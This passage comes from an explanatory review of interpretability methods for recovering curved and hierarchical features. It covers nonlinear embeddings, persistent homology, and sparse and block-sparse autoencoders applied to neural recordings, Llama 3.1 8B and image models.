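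UMAP and t-SNE put more weight on keeping neighbours together. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot can be misleading because the method largely ignores the overall arrangement. UMAP arguably preserves more of it, but also distorts data that need more dimensions than the plot has. Using the circular-track recordings, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues reconstructed neural activity more accurately from these two methods' embeddings than from the others, but decoded position no more accurately. In data from more complex behaviour, nonlinear methods tended to find fewer dimensions, but the results were sometimes harder to interpret. The coordinates from nonlinear methods are not weighted sums of neurons, so they give a researcher no fixed direction to read or change.

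Persistent homology, a topological method, tests whether data points form a ring without needing a plot. The analyst connects all points closer than r, fills in every triangle whose sides are connected, and gradually increases r. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form a loop at r = 0.52 that fills in at r = 1.73. Loops caused by noise usually last over a much shorter range of r. A torus has two independent lasting loops and an enclosed cavity.

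This test can distinguish a ring from the open arc that PCA produces from a random walk. It can fail if the ring has a gap because the animal never faced some directions, or if noisy points fill the centre. It also does not identify which variable a loop represents. A single slow excursion that returns to its starting point can also form a loop.

### Dictionaries for curves and hierarchies

Researchers can also keep an ordinary sparse autoencoder and group its latents afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents were needed to reconstruct each of several known curves. Reconstruction kept improving well beyond the ideal number, which is the dimension of the subspace containing the curve, because many partly redundant latents each covered some of the curve. When the curve represented calendar years, some latents responded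 to the same final digit in every decade, while others carried information about the decade.

Atoms for distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions, so comparing their directions is a poor way to find which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, which estimates a coupling between each pair of latents while controlling for all the others. The coupling is positive for latents that jointly span a subspace and tend to be active together, and negative for latents that tile different parts of a curve and tend to exclude each other. The method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers consider it a workaround because latents that respond to several variables make the groups less distinct.

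Matching pursuit suits hierarchies in which a specific feature adds something orthogonal to a general one, because the encoder chooses each new atom to fit what the earlier ones left over. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested this on 20 artificial concepts, 11 of them parents and nine children. Two ordinary types of autoencoder absorbed general features into specific ones. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels separate but distorted the relations between siblings. The matching-pursuit version recovered both the levels and the sibling relations, unless siblings were very similar. It also reconstructed activity in four image models more accurately for a given number of active latents. However, each atom is still a single direction, so the method does not represent a ring as a single item.

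Block-sparse featurizers do this by replacing single atoms with small groups. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, write the activity as

x ≈ Σ D_g z_g,

where each block D_g holds a few directions and z_g gives a position within the subspace they span. Two of their three versions keep only the blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖. For the ring (cos θ, sin θ), this length is 1 at every angle, so a single block with two directions represents all of it and dividing the ring among more blocks brings no gain in sparsity. In tests on artificial mixtures of curves and lines, the matched block recovered between 93% and 97% of a feature's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. In the image model DINOv3, most of the recovered concepts had two to four dimensions. In an older image network, InceptionV1, the method showed that units known as curve detectors,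 each tuned to a different orientation, read from one continuous curve.

An independent test found a smaller but still clear advantage for blocks. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) generated activity from 64 straight and 64 curved features. Blocks recovered 77% of the variance on average, and single latents recovered 36%. Grouping the latents afterwards raised their average to as much as 65% when features occurred independently, but to at most 59% when some features tended to occur together. This co-occurrence did not affect the blocks.

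Some curves still split between two blocks, usually in nearly orthogonal directions, even when there were as many blocks as features. Making overlapping blocks compete during training reduced the problem and raised the share of well-recovered curves from 77% to 90% in the harder dataset. In real image models trained without this change, most of the tested features were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to alter many blocks at once to see an effect.

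Choosing the block size is also difficult. Three-dimensional blocks sometimes merged up to three unrelated linear features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but every selection rule they tested favoured the wrong sizes or otherwise failed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions within each block, so the block's effective size can adapt to the feature.
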